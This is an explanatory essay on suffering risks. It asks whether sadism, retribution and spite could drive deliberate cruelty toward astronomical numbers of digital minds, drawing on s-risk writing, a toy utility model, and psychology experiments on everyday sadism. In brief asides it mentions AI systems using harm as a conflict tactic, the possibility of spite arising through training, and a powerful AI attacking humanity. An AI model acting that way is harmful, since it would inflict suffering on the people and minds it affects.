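# Could motives for deliberate cruelty scale to astronomical numbers of victims?

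## What would it mean for cruelty to scale?

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the possibility of an event that brings about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering in Earth's history so far. It cites published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds (ten million billion billion) and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed that of every atrocity and plague to date.

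Most accounts of how suffering could reach an astronomical scale involve no cruelty. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts these risks by cause. Incidental suffering is a by-product of something else that people want, as the misery of farmed animals is a by-product of cheap meat. Natural suffering includes the hunger and disease of wild animals. Agential suffering is inflicted deliberately. He lists sadism, hatred between groups and vengeance as causes, though he expects sadism to be quite rare and hopes that laws and social pressure will hold it in check. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, likewise judges the deliberate creation of suffering an unlikely goal for any given agent, but adds that most of the ways it might come about have precedents.

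The motive for deliberate cruelty is uncommon, and its reach has so far been limited. It is still worth worrying about because circumstances may have limited its reach more than the nature of the motive did.

### The old limits on cruelty

In the past, anyone who wanted to hurt a great many people had to find, catch, hold and hurt them, or pay others to do it. Victims could escape, lose consciousness or die, and guards needed wages and sleep. Sotala and Gloor mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tortured members for impure thoughts and kidnapped and tortured those who left. These victims were people the cult already knew. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the general point that one person or a small group could historically do little harm without control of a state. Stalin's secret police, who tortured hundreds of thousands of people, had a state's prisons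 and payroll.

Digital minds would loosen both limits, the supply of victims and the labour. A digital mind runs on a computer and could be either a detailed copy of a human brain or something engineers designed from scratch. Philosophers dispute whether such a mind could feel anything. The question of astronomical cruelty more or less depends on the assumption that it could, since nobody expects there to be 10^25 biological humans.

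Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is easy to copy exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow until hardware ran short, and people could go on building hardware for as long as its output paid for it. If an owner deletes one mind, a fully formed replacement can start at once, whereas humans take nine months to produce a baby. Each mind would probably also need little energy. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. Tormenting each additional copy would take a cruel person no more effort than starting it, because a computer could repeat what he did to the first mind without his involvement.

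Digital minds could also run fast. Shulman and Bostrom infer that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. At a thousandfold speed, a mind would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. The cost of hardware rises roughly in proportion to speed at first, and more steeply near the limits of the technology. Someone with a fixed stock of machines could therefore use them to add victims or to give each victim a longer ordeal in the same calendar time. Running a thousand minds at human pace would cost about as much, and produce about as much total experience, as running one mind at a thousand times that pace.

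Shulman and Bostrom wrote mainly about benefit, asking what people would owe to beings who could gain enormously from small amounts of resources. Their points about copying and speed also apply to harm with little change. But although technology would make mass cruelty require few resources, that isn't evidence that anybody would want it.

One of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios shows that a huge number of victims doesn't prove that anyone had a huge appetite for hurting. They imagine vast simulated worlds in which players fight crowds of characters who can suffer. In today's games a player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so each player of such a game could have thousands of victims. Sotala and Gloor discuss this under technologies that enable cruelty, but Baumann classifies violent entertainment of the same sort as incidental harm, because the audience wants a spectacle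 and the suffering is a by-product. A fair test is whether the player would enjoy the game just as much if he learned that the characters felt nothing. Most players of today's games know that their opponents feel nothing and enjoy themselves anyway, which favours Baumann's classification.

### Number, duration and intensity

"More cruelty" may mean more victims, longer suffering for each victim, or more intense suffering. These can vary independently. For example, a tyrant who keeps one rival in agony for a million subjective years enormously increases the duration of suffering without increasing the number of victims.

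Suffering could also scale in intensity. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution had reason to make some pains very strong, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal offers a comparable gain. An engineer need not stay within the range that evolution produced, and they allow that misery more completely outside human experience might be possible. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *digital minds must be protected from torture*, relies mostly on this argument about intensity. Its author reports a common objection, that anyone who wants to torture animals in secret can already do so quite easily, and replies that digital minds could suffer far more than any biological creature, and perhaps for longer, though the author cautions that the relation between a computer's speed and the speed of a mind running on it is subtle. This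 reply concerns how much each victim could suffer, so it doesn't show that more than a few sadists would want more than a handful of victims.

The dispute over whether cruelty scales is mainly about the number of victims. Speeding up a mind takes more and more resources as the hardware nears its limits. Intensity may also have a maximum, perhaps at the point where pain takes up all of a mind's attention, although Shulman and Bostrom think a larger mind might hold more pain. The number of victims is limited only by the available resources. Evidence of other wishes is also easily mistaken for evidence of a wish for many victims. For example, a woman may want her daughter's murderer to suffer forever without wanting anyone else to suffer.

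Copied minds complicate the counting of victims. Shulman and Bostrom note that it is unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. The simplest convention is to count every running copy, since each would presumably suffer separately.

### Sadism, retribution and spite

Sadism is wanting others to suffer for its own sake, apart from any belief that they deserve it. An everyday case is the player who joins an online game only to wreck the evening of strangers and who relishes their fury. The retributive motive is wanting someone to suffer because one believes he deserves it: a woman whose bicycle has gone from its rack hopes that the thief falls off and breaks a leg. Spite is wanting to frustrate what another agent wants, whether or not that agent suffers. A man who buys the last ticket to a concert he has no wish to hear, so that his former friend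 cannot go, acts from spite, and he may be content even if the friend never finds out why the hall was full. (Researchers have also asked whether training could produce spite in AI systems.)

One way to distinguish these motives is to ask what discovery would end each of them. The sadist loses interest if he learns that his victim feels nothing. The cyclist's wish should end if she remembers that she lent the bicycle to her brother. The spiteful man has wasted his money if his friend never wanted to go.

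For the question of scale, a definition of "sadism" that excludes retribution works better than the broader one used by Jim Buhler, who writes on reducing s-risks. Buhler's definition covers any intrinsic preference for more suffering, including one that depends on believing the sufferer deserves it. This makes sense, since sadists and avengers both want the pain itself and not some further result. But the two motives may end for different reasons. A sadist's appetite ends when he has had enough, while a wish to see the guilty suffer might last as long as there are guilty people left, even if the avenger grows weary. The motives also differ in how common they are. DiGiovanni observes that few people want suffering indiscriminately, while many feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. Using one label for both could lead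 readers to imagine a motive as common as retribution and as ferocious as sadism, which hardly anyone has.

Real people mix these motives. Some Roman gladiators were convicted criminals, so a spectator could enjoy the bloodshed and approve of the punishment at the same time.

The scale of instrumental cruelty, the infliction of suffering as a means to something else, depends on the aim it serves. An interrogator who wants confessions needs as many victims as he needs confessions, and Stalin's police, who tortured people into admitting to invented treason, wanted very many. Threats could involve even more victims. If one party cares about how many minds suffer, an enemy can put more pressure on it by threatening more of them, and Sotala and Gloor raise the possibility that civilisations might create suffering precisely to extort those who want to reduce it. DiGiovanni describes conflicts between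 AI systems that use harm as a tactic although none of them values it for its own sake. Cases like these might involve astronomical numbers of victims without any wish to hurt them, so they could occur even if hatred has limits. Instrumental cruelty is not always easy to distinguish from retribution in practice. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the torture in Stalin's Gulag and in the prisons of the Khmer Rouge often seemed to exceed what deterrence, information or control required, which suggests that the torturers also had retributive motives.

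### Ceilings, and the argument about them

A motive scales if it leads to more victims roughly in proportion to its holder's resources. If a vengeful man with one enemy doubles his fortune, he may take a more elaborate revenge, but he will still have only one enemy. His motive is bounded, meaning that beyond some point further victims add almost nothing to his satisfaction. With a linear motive, the billionth victim matters as much to the holder as the first. Such a person would be scope-sensitive, because he would respond to how many individuals suffer and not only to whether anyone does. Many motives presumably fall somewhere in between, with satisfaction that has no definite ceiling but grows ever more slowly as victims are added. In practice, these behave much like bounded motives.

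A motive with a ceiling could still produce many victims, because the ceiling might be very high or because low ceilings add up across many people. The Forum post describes the second danger, with private citizens free to run any program they like on their own powerful computers. As an invented example, if one person in a million tormented ten digital minds, a population of a trillion would produce ten million victims. That would be horrifying, but the total would grow with the number of cruel people, not with any one person's wealth, and it would stay at one victim per hundred thousand inhabitants. For cruelty to consume a large part of the future, someone with great power would need a motive closer to linear.

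Critics doubt that such people exist, for three reasons. First, they say the wish to hurt is aimed at particular victims. People hate a rival, a former husband or the family across the road, not a stranger whom someone would have to create in order to hurt. Second, they say the wish is soon satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom lend this some incidental support by noting that boredom and tolerance wear down most human rewards with repetition, and there is no obvious reason for cruelty to be exempt. Third, critics say cruelty would compete with other uses of resources. Anyone who controlled a galaxy would want other things from it, and machines used for torture would be unavailable for those. DiGiovanni, who takes s-risks seriously, lists most agents' incentive to pursue other goals among the general reasons to think s-risks very improbable.

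This is a strong case for ordinary people. Even *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which argues for taking the danger seriously, accepts that most people want to punish only a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers and do not endorse truly extreme or permanent suffering. Copying makes the claim about particular victims a little less secure than it looks, because a man with one enemy could in principle have a million copies of him. But he might not want them, since one victim might satisfy his hatred and the copies would have done him no wrong that the original had not.

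There are four main replies. The first is that a person who wants the guilty to suffer has a class of people in mind rather than particular individuals, so the number of victims he wants may rise with the number of offenders. The second is that belief in hell includes the idea of just punishment without end, and a believer with sufficiently advanced technology might try to build the hell that scripture describes. The third is that ideological fanaticism, meaning dogmatic certainty joined to hatred of an enemy group and readiness to use any violence against it, can make whole populations seem to deserve suffering and can put cruel leaders in charge of movements whose ambitions have no natural end. The fourth is that boredom and tolerance are features of evolved brains, and somebody might one day build a mind that wanted suffering and never had enough of it.

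## Would cruelty lose out to other uses of resources?

Critics expect that nearly everyone with enough computers to torment a trillion minds would use them for something else. This expectation is part of a broader optimism about the long-term future, according to which people seldom want others to suffer and mostly cause suffering while pursuing other goals.

### The optimistic case

West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, describes how an acquaintance talked him out of a pessimism based on the treatment of farmed animals. The United States, with about 320 million people, was killing some ten billion land animals a year for food, most of them from factory farms, and technology had made their lives worse. Chickens once needed time outdoors to avoid vitamin D deficiency, but synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them indoors all their lives, and antibiotics let farmers pack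 them densely. West feared that if that trend continued, a more advanced civilisation would contain more misery.

The acquaintance answered that nobody had wanted the chickens to suffer. People are lazy, and the easiest way to produce tasty food happened to involve suffering. Once an easier way comes along that doesn't, they will use that instead. Cars and trucks have already replaced horses and mules, and West expects meat grown without a conscious animal to eventually be more efficient to produce than conventional meat. Similarly, he argues that machines that feel nothing could replace slaves in harvesting cocoa. Most people will also go to a little trouble to prevent suffering, and technology should reduce the trouble required.

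West observes that some people pay extra for meat they believe is more humane, or for chocolate made without slave labour. He knows of no large group that goes out of its way to make farmed animals suffer more, and nobody seems to seek out chocolate because slaves produced it. If a desire to cause suffering were widespread, companies would presumably sell products to satisfy it.

This is decent evidence that most people don't want suffering in general, but it is weaker evidence about what sadists and avengers want. A sadist gets little from pain he will never see on a cocoa farm, and revenge is rarely a motive for harming hens. Some people did pay to watch animals suffer at bear-baitings.

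One reader of West's post suggested that the easiest way to make a simulated game world realistic might be to give it conscious characters, in which case even a very small fraction of people could cause astronomical suffering. West agreed that his argument weakens if consciousness turns out to be useful for many things. Another reader pointed out that total suffering might not fall even if its share does, because the population could grow enormously. A third cited torture for religious reasons as an example of systematic and unnecessary sadism. West replied that a desire for power seemed to explain the historical cases better than a desire for suffering as an end in itself. A desire for power may well explain a public burning, which frightens the crowd, but it is a poorer explanation of torture that continues in secret after the victim has confessed.

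West also says that it would take effort for things to go badly. That has been true of malice, since many people who would enjoy an enemy's pain never cause any. But technology that makes kindness easier can make cruelty easier too, and once a computer can torment victims unattended, laziness no longer prevents much cruelty.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a more abstract version of the optimistic case in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They compare what powerful future agents will want for others with what we would want for others after long and careful reflection. These preferences could be parallel (they agree), orthogonal (future agents care about things that leave us indifferent) or anti-parallel (future agents value exactly what we would consider bad). They expect agents who reflect on morality to end up closer to parallel than to anti-parallel. If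 values drift instead, they expect something close to orthogonal, because there are far more ways to want something unrelated than to want the exact opposite. They accept that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences exist, but judge that the large majority of people's preferences about others are positive, though they admit this is hard to quantify.

The argument about drift is sound for values that change at random, but human vengefulness didn't arise that way. An agent could also create a great many victims without wanting the opposite of everything we want. If it were rich, one cruel wish among a hundred decent ones could be enough.

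Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that minds designed for agony would suffer far more per unit of resources than minds designed for work, whose suffering would be a side effect. Deliberate cruelty could therefore matter a great deal even if it were rare. But they expect minds designed for bliss to be much more common, and they conclude that human expansion into space looks good on balance from most moral views that give weight to welfare, though not from those most concerned with preventing suffering.

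This conclusion matters to people deciding whether to work on preventing human extinction. Prioritizing that work depends on assuming that human survival and expansion would be highly positive, according to an essay from the Sentience Institute. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz with reasons why preventing extinction could be harmful in expectation. Even if Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right about the balance, the number of victims could be astronomical, because a good future might contain a huge number of happy minds and a smaller but still huge number of tormented ones.

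### A worked example

The number of victims a powerful person would want depends on how quickly his satisfaction from cruelty fades compared with his satisfaction from everything else. The following example illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose an agent has R units of resources, each of which could support one victim. He uses x units for cruelty and keeps y for all his other purposes, so x + y = R. He chooses the split that maximises ln(y) + v(x), where ln(y) is the natural logarithm of y and represents his satisfaction from the units he keeps, and v(x) is his satisfaction from having x victims. The logarithm is a common way to represent satisfaction that grows ever more slowly. Going from one million units to two million pleases him as much as going from two million to four million. At the best split, one more unit adds 1/y to his satisfaction in either use.

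In the first case, his satisfaction from x victims is v = 0.01(1 − e^(−x/100)). This can never exceed 0.01, which is about what he would get from having 1% more to spend on his other purposes, and the first hundred victims give him 63% of it. He keeps almost all his resources for those other purposes, and his total satisfaction is highest at roughly 100 × ln(R/10,000) victims. That is about 1,840 victims with R = 10^12 and about 5,990 with R = 10^30, so multiplying his resources by a billion billion little more than triples the number of victims.

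Now let v = 0.01 ln(x). Cruelty still matters much less to him than his other purposes, but the satisfaction he gets from it fades at the same rate as the satisfaction he gets from them. He therefore spends about 1% of his resources on it however rich he is. That means about 10^10 victims when he has 10^12 units, and about 10^28 when he has 10^30.

Finally, suppose that v = 0.000001x, so that every victim adds the same one millionth. He keeps a million units for his other purposes and spends the rest on cruelty, because until he has kept a million, another unit for those purposes is worth more to him than another victim.

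| Satisfaction from cruelty | Victims if R = 10^5 | Victims if R = 10^12 | Victims if R = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: 0.01(1 − e^(−x/100)) | 230 | 1,840 | 5,990 |
| Logarithmic: 0.01 ln(x) | 990 | about 10^10 | about 10^28 |
| Linear: 0.000001x | none | all but a million units | all but a million units |

When R is 100,000, the linear agent has no victims, because his other wants still come first, while the agent with a ceiling has 230. Anyone judging them by their behaviour at that level of wealth would wrongly trust the linear agent more. People's current behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about the shape of their motives than it seems, at least for people whose resources might grow enormously.

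Cruelty may have diminishing returns, as critics say, and still claim a very large number of victims. The logarithmic agent has diminishing returns, and so does an agent with v = 0.01√x. For the second agent, the millionth victim adds only one two-thousandth as much value as the first, yet with a trillion units he would devote 99.98% of them to cruelty, because the returns on his other wants diminish even faster. The number of victims stays small only if the returns on cruelty diminish much faster than those on the agent's other wants.

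A ceiling on the satisfaction an agent gets from cruelty helps only if he also wants something that has no ceiling, or a much higher one. If we replace ln(y) in the first case with 1 − e^(−y/100), his other wants become as easy to satisfy as his cruelty. He would then keep only about 460 units more than he spent on victims, and with a trillion units he would have nearly half a trillion victims. But by that point each extra victim would please him so little that the slightest scruple, or the effort of starting another machine, would stop him.

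Real people have scruples, which the example leaves out. Someone who enjoys an enemy's humiliation may also feel pity or shame, and if these feelings outweigh the pleasure from the start, he will have no victims however rich he becomes.

### Modest wants and hungry wants

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered when a powerful AI would attack humanity and when it would cooperate. One of his suggestions was to build AI systems whose demands people could meet with few resources. Such an AI would have little to gain from a successful attack, since cooperation would already give it most of what it wanted, whereas an AI that always wanted more resources would have much more to gain.

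However, a motive's ceiling may be very high. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, points out that an AI that can be fully satisfied might still need a whole solar system or galaxy to get there. The same problem applies to the ceiling in the worked example, since a sadist's motive is bounded whether it takes a few hundred victims or a few hundred quadrillion to make them nearly content.

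Human wants also vary in how much it takes to satisfy them, and some philosophers think moral aims take more than selfish ones. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that a person's selfish wants usually weaken quickly as he gets richer, because he can eat only so many dinners. If he wants to save lives, though, the thousandth life may seem as worth saving as the first. With enough wealth, someone with even a weak wish to do good would therefore spend almost everything on it. The same mathematics describes the linear agent in the worked example, except that the agent there values cruelty.

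Forethought thinks the argument gives some reason for hope but doubts that it shows most resources will go to altruism. It supports the view that, if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever wants fade most slowly as they are met, and these may be nothing like altruism. Someone might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or to build ever more shrines to himself. He might think 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as good as 1,000. Ideological wants may also fade slowly or not at all.

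The behaviour of today's billionaires gives the argument little support. By Forethought's figures, they hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. Great wealth evidently hasn't exhausted their other wants. This is mildly reassuring about cruelty too, since any hidden linear taste for it would also come after those other wants. But even the richest person alive owns only a tiny part of one planet, so we can't infer from his spending what he would do with a galaxy.

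Sadism resembles a selfish want because the sadist seeks his own enjoyment. Enjoyment tends to fade, though how fast it fades in this case is a question for psychology. Retribution is more like a moral aim. Someone who thinks every unpunished murder is a separate injustice has, by his own standards, as much reason to punish the thousandth murderer as the first. The number of murderers may limit him before his resources do. Still, if great wealth lets people's moral aims take over from their selfish ones, that is reassuring only to the extent that their moral aims are humane.

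Cruelty has to compete with a person's other wants for every unit he spends, but it doesn't have to compete with what other people want. A sadist who owns a moon can do as he likes with it, whatever his neighbours do with theirs. Forethought guesses, very roughly, that altruists would be ten times as common among people with more or less linear wants as in the population at large. Most of the other linear wants would presumably have nothing to do with cruelty either, so together these wants would keep down cruelty's share of total resources. They wouldn't eliminate it unless somebody bought out the cruel owners or stopped them.

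### Paying cruel agents to stop

Ord, in *Moral Trade*, describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well, if doing so cost the majority little.

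Indifference is the easy case, because the majority loses nothing it values. A cruel agent does lose something by stopping, and in the worked example, how much he would want in return depends greatly on how his motive scales with the number of victims. If his cruelty has a ceiling, he would free every victim for about 1% more resources. If he had a trillion units, he would want ten billion more, or over five million for each of his 1,840 victims. That is a lot per victim, but a rich society could provide it. The logarithmic agent would want about 25% more resources to give up all but one of his ten billion victims.

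No payment would persuade the linear agent to give up his trillion victims. They are worth a million to him, on a scale where doubling the resources he keeps for other purposes is worth about 0.7. He would also spend any unrestricted payment on more victims, at one victim per unit, so the buyers would have to make sure that their payment did not fund cruelty elsewhere.

Forethought comes to a similar view of trade in general. Trade works well between what it calls resource-compatible views, which the same resources can almost fully satisfy at once. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could found a society whose members were both blissful and wise. Large gains from trade are unlikely when both sides have linear wants and each needs resources arranged in its own very particular way. It is hard to see what arrangement would satisfy both a sadist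 and someone who wants to prevent suffering. Convincing imitations that felt nothing would satisfy a player of violent games, but not a sadist in the strict sense, who wants victims that really suffer.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values who compete for power can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. A cruel faction that feared defeat might accept such a deal. If a modest share of resources would nearly satisfy its motive, it would much prefer getting that share for certain to gambling on a larger one. A faction that valued each additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent between a certain half and an even chance of getting everything, so only the losses from fighting would give it a reason to settle. Even if it settled, it might insist on using its half for cruelty.

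Some agents would refuse at any price. Psychologists call a value sacred when its holder regards trading it for money or comfort as a betrayal. In Iran, the family of a murdered person may insist on the killer's execution or may spare him, often in return for money. Some families accept and others refuse, so the wish for retribution is sometimes for sale and sometimes not. A ruler who believed that justice or God required a punishment would probably regard an offer to stop it as a bribe, and doubling the offer would only make it a larger bribe. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad and find bargains that people would miss. This would help parties who want to trade but don't trust each other. It would do nothing for a buyer facing someone who won't sell. (Whether fanatics who refuse to bargain would also want more victims as their power grew is a separate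 matter.)

Buying off cruelty also rewards people who pretend to be cruel. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. Bob would pay a real sadist to stop, but he may be unable to tell the sadist from Alice, and he can expect more threats once others learn that he pays. If some threats fail and the people who made them carry them out, the victims suffer as much as a sadist's would. Forethought warns that, on views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources.

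A society that abhorred torture could ban it without paying anyone to refrain from it. Forethought lists majority bans among the dangers to a good future, since a majority might prohibit things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. The same power would be useful against torture. But a ban works only if the cruel agent is too weak to ignore it, and he may not be. If one ruler owned everything, nobody else could stop him or have anything to offer him in exchange for stopping.

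### Small shares of very large totals

Even if the optimists are right and people spend 99% of all resources on things other than cruelty, the remaining 1% could still support an astronomical number of victims. On the published estimate, a single star might support 10^25 minds, and 1% of that is 10^23. That is about a trillion times the roughly 10^11 human beings who have ever lived.

Shulman and Bostrom use similar arithmetic to compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to the digital minds, and the third gives 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that the third is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total welfare. Ordinary humans might also find it at least 90% as desirable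 as having everything, because 0.01% of such wealth would still be many times what humanity owns today. But if sadists received 0.01% of 10^30 units, they could have 10^26 victims.

The total number of victims also depends on how many people own the resources, and dividing them more widely can raise or lower it. In the worked example, one owner of 10^30 units whose cruelty had a ceiling would have 5,990 victims. If the same units were divided equally among 10^18 owners, each would have a trillion. If only one in a million of them had this motive, those 10^12 owners would have 1,840 victims each, or nearly two quadrillion in all. With linear motives, dividing the resources can reduce the total. A single owner would devote almost everything to cruelty, but if there were so many owners that none had more than a million units, even the cruel ones would have no victims, because none would have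 satisfied his other wants. Spreading power widely therefore protects well against a linear sadist, but poorly against a large population of ordinary sadists who each want a few victims.

Shulman and Bostrom think that a consensus policy should include measures to reduce the potential for producing extreme misery very efficiently, even if humans have to give something up. Since humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, they expect many moral views to support this. Such measures would have to restrict what people may do with their own resources, because a settlement that gave every group a small share to use as it pleased would also give one to sadists.

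## Does the pleasure of hurting grow with the number of victims?

The agents' appetites for cruelty in the worked example were made up. Psychologists have tried to measure real people's, but they can't ethically let anyone hurt a crowd, so most of their evidence comes from experiments in which participants had the chance to hurt insects or a stranger in the next room.

### Insects and noise blasts

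*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments with psychology students. In the first, 71 students chose between four unpleasant jobs: killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill were given three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so they all survived.

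Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill, and the same share chose to help. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about sadism were more likely to choose killing. A score one standard deviation higher went with about twice the odds, after the researchers controlled for sex, fear of insects, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. When they left out sex and fear of insects, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

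Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure. This is about the best laboratory evidence that pleasure grows with the number of victims, but it is weak. The researchers compared different people, so those who enjoyed killing the first bug may have gone on to kill the other two while the rest stopped. Three victims are also too few to show whether pleasure levels off. In the worked example, the agent whose satisfaction levels off after a few hundred victims still gets 98% as much satisfaction from the third victim as from the first.

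In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent supposedly in another room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with loud noise for up to five seconds. The opponent was really a computer that never blasted them, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could blast the opponent at will, while others first had to count letters in several paragraphs of nonsense each time. When blasting took no extra work, both psychopathy and sadism predicted harsher blasts, and the more sadistic students turned up the noise after they saw that the opponent wouldn't fight back. When it did take work, only sadism seemed to predict who would do it, but with the other traits taken into account, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08, when the usual threshold is 0.05).

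If the result is real, some people will make a small sacrifice to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them. But the game offered only one stranger, so they made that sacrifice to blast the same person again.

Later studies support the basic finding. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reported eight studies with 2,255 participants in all. Some participants chose how loud a noise another person would hear, and others chose how much hot sauce someone who hated spicy food would have to eat. More sadistic people were more aggressive, even after the researchers controlled for impulsiveness and other unpleasant traits, and they felt more pleasure during the aggression.

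Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, gave 120 people a bug-grinding task and a noise-blasting task, and measured their pleasure before and after each. According to Dolan (2025), in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, 11% felt more pleasure after grinding the bugs than before, and 20% did after blasting the noise. Coldhearted participants enjoyed the grinding more, but coldheartedness didn't predict how many bugs a person ground. This is weak evidence that people can enjoy cruelty more without wanting more victims.

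### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers usually identify sadists by questionnaire. Foulkes (2019) reviews the field in *Sadism* and finds faults in all the existing scales. The scale from the insect experiment includes the statement "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", which fits a bad temper better than enjoyment of cruelty. Another scale has an item about knowing how to hurt someone with words alone, which nearly everyone knows how to do. Some scales include items about lacking empathy, which is closer to psychopathy. None of the items Foulkes quotes is about how many people the respondent would like to hurt.

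Researchers also disagree about whether sadists want pleasure or power. Foulkes defines sadism by pleasure, partly because someone who hurts people to gain power over them may want that power because he enjoys it. The difference could matter a lot for scale, because a sadist who enjoys watching people squirm can pay attention to only so many of them. Enjoying power doesn't require the same attention to each victim. A ruler can enjoy commanding a hundred million people he will never meet, and he may be pleased to add a hundred million more.

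He could also command them without hurting them, so a desire for power extends more naturally to many subjects than to many victims. But for someone like O'Brien, the torturer in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, wanting more subjects would mean wanting more victims, because he thinks a man can be sure of his power over another only by making him suffer. We can't tell from the experiments how common such people are.

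### Does the pleasure wear off?

Critics expect sadists to eventually get bored of cruelty and stop. There is some evidence that the pleasure is at least brief. David Chester, describing the eight studies for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, writes that sadistic participants felt no lingering pleasure and, soon after hurting someone, reported more sadness and anger than other participants did. Foulkes adds that this held even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier mood, and that nobody yet knows why.

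Chester conjectures that a sadist who feels worse after hurting someone might respond by looking for another victim, much as a heavy drinker may treat a hangover with another drink. Most people would stop going to a restaurant if they felt worse after every visit, but feeling worse might not deter a sadist in the same way. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same sadists over many occasions.

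The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Keith Campbell had earlier proposed a different mechanism for escalation, called an opponent process. In this theory, a strong feeling sets off an opposite one, which brings the body back to normal. With repetition, the original feeling weakens and the opposite one grows. A first parachute jump may be mostly terror, with some relief at the end, but by the fiftieth the terror has shrunk and the elation has grown. Likewise, hurting someone may at first distress the person who does it, and the pleasure may begin as a reaction to that distress. As the distress fades with practice, the pleasure comes to dominate, and a few people start to crave it.

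Chester's participants felt pleasure during the act and misery afterwards, which is the opposite order from a parachute jump and more like taking a drug. Either pattern could lead to escalation, because drug users also need larger doses as the high weakens and the low gets worse. But short laboratory sessions can't show whether most sadists would escalate or lose interest.

The bad mood afterwards may also occur only in sadists. In *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, an experiment with junior high school pupils, both mild and severe aggression reduced negative feelings, but only mild aggression increased positive ones.

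There is one hint that the number of victims can escalate. In 2007, Martens and colleagues, whose insect task inspired the one used by Buckels and colleagues, found that killing some insects led people to kill more. Sadism needn't be the reason, though, because someone who has just killed several insects may kill more to persuade himself that the first killings weren't wrong.

### More victims or worse treatment

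A sadist whose pleasure is fading can hurt the same victim more severely, for longer, or in a new way instead of finding more victims. He can also replace the victim with someone new, which increases the number of victims over his lifetime but not the number who suffer at once.

The evidence Foulkes reports on convicted offenders mostly links sadism to longer ordeals rather than more victims. In one comparison, sex offenders diagnosed with sexual sadism were more likely than other sex offenders to prepare in advance, attack without provocation and prolong the offence. A meta-analysis found that neither the diagnosis nor sadistic behaviour in general increased the risk of further violent or sexual offences. If sadism normally created a need for more and more victims, we would expect sadistic offenders to reoffend more often.

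This evidence has a serious gap because researchers can count only the offences they know about. Foulkes also cites work suggesting that sadistic killers are more likely to destroy evidence and leave bodies in remote places, so they may be better at avoiding detection. Prison and fear of arrest also limit repeat offending, but neither would restrain someone who tormented digital minds on a computer nobody inspected. Nearly all the research concerns sexual crimes, and other kinds of sadists may behave differently.

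A sadist who tires of each victim after a week and moves on to another would have about 2,600 victims in fifty years. His time limits that number, so a larger fortune would hardly change it. If he instead started with one victim and needed twice as many each year to get the same thrill, he would need 2^50, or about a quadrillion, after fifty years. Nothing in the experiments suggests that anyone's appetite grows like this, and it is hard to see how he could feel the difference between a quadrillion victims and half a quadrillion.

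Boredom may also protect digital victims less than human ones, since a computer can keep tormenting them unattended. If the sadist never switched it off, all 2,600 victims could still be suffering at the end of the fifty years, most of them long after he had forgotten about them.

### Watching and knowing

The critics' claim that people want to hurt particular victims doesn't fit sadism very well. Chester reports that sadistic participants were often just as aggressive towards innocent people as towards people who had insulted or rejected them. The students who counted letters so that they could blast a stranger had no quarrel with him either. The kind of victim may still matter. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review of research, notes that people who saw themselves as more similar to the bugs killed fewer of them. But a sadist evidently doesn't need a personal enemy, so he might be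 satisfied with hurting a mind that he had created an hour earlier. Still, someone who is willing to hurt anybody may want to hurt only one person at a time.

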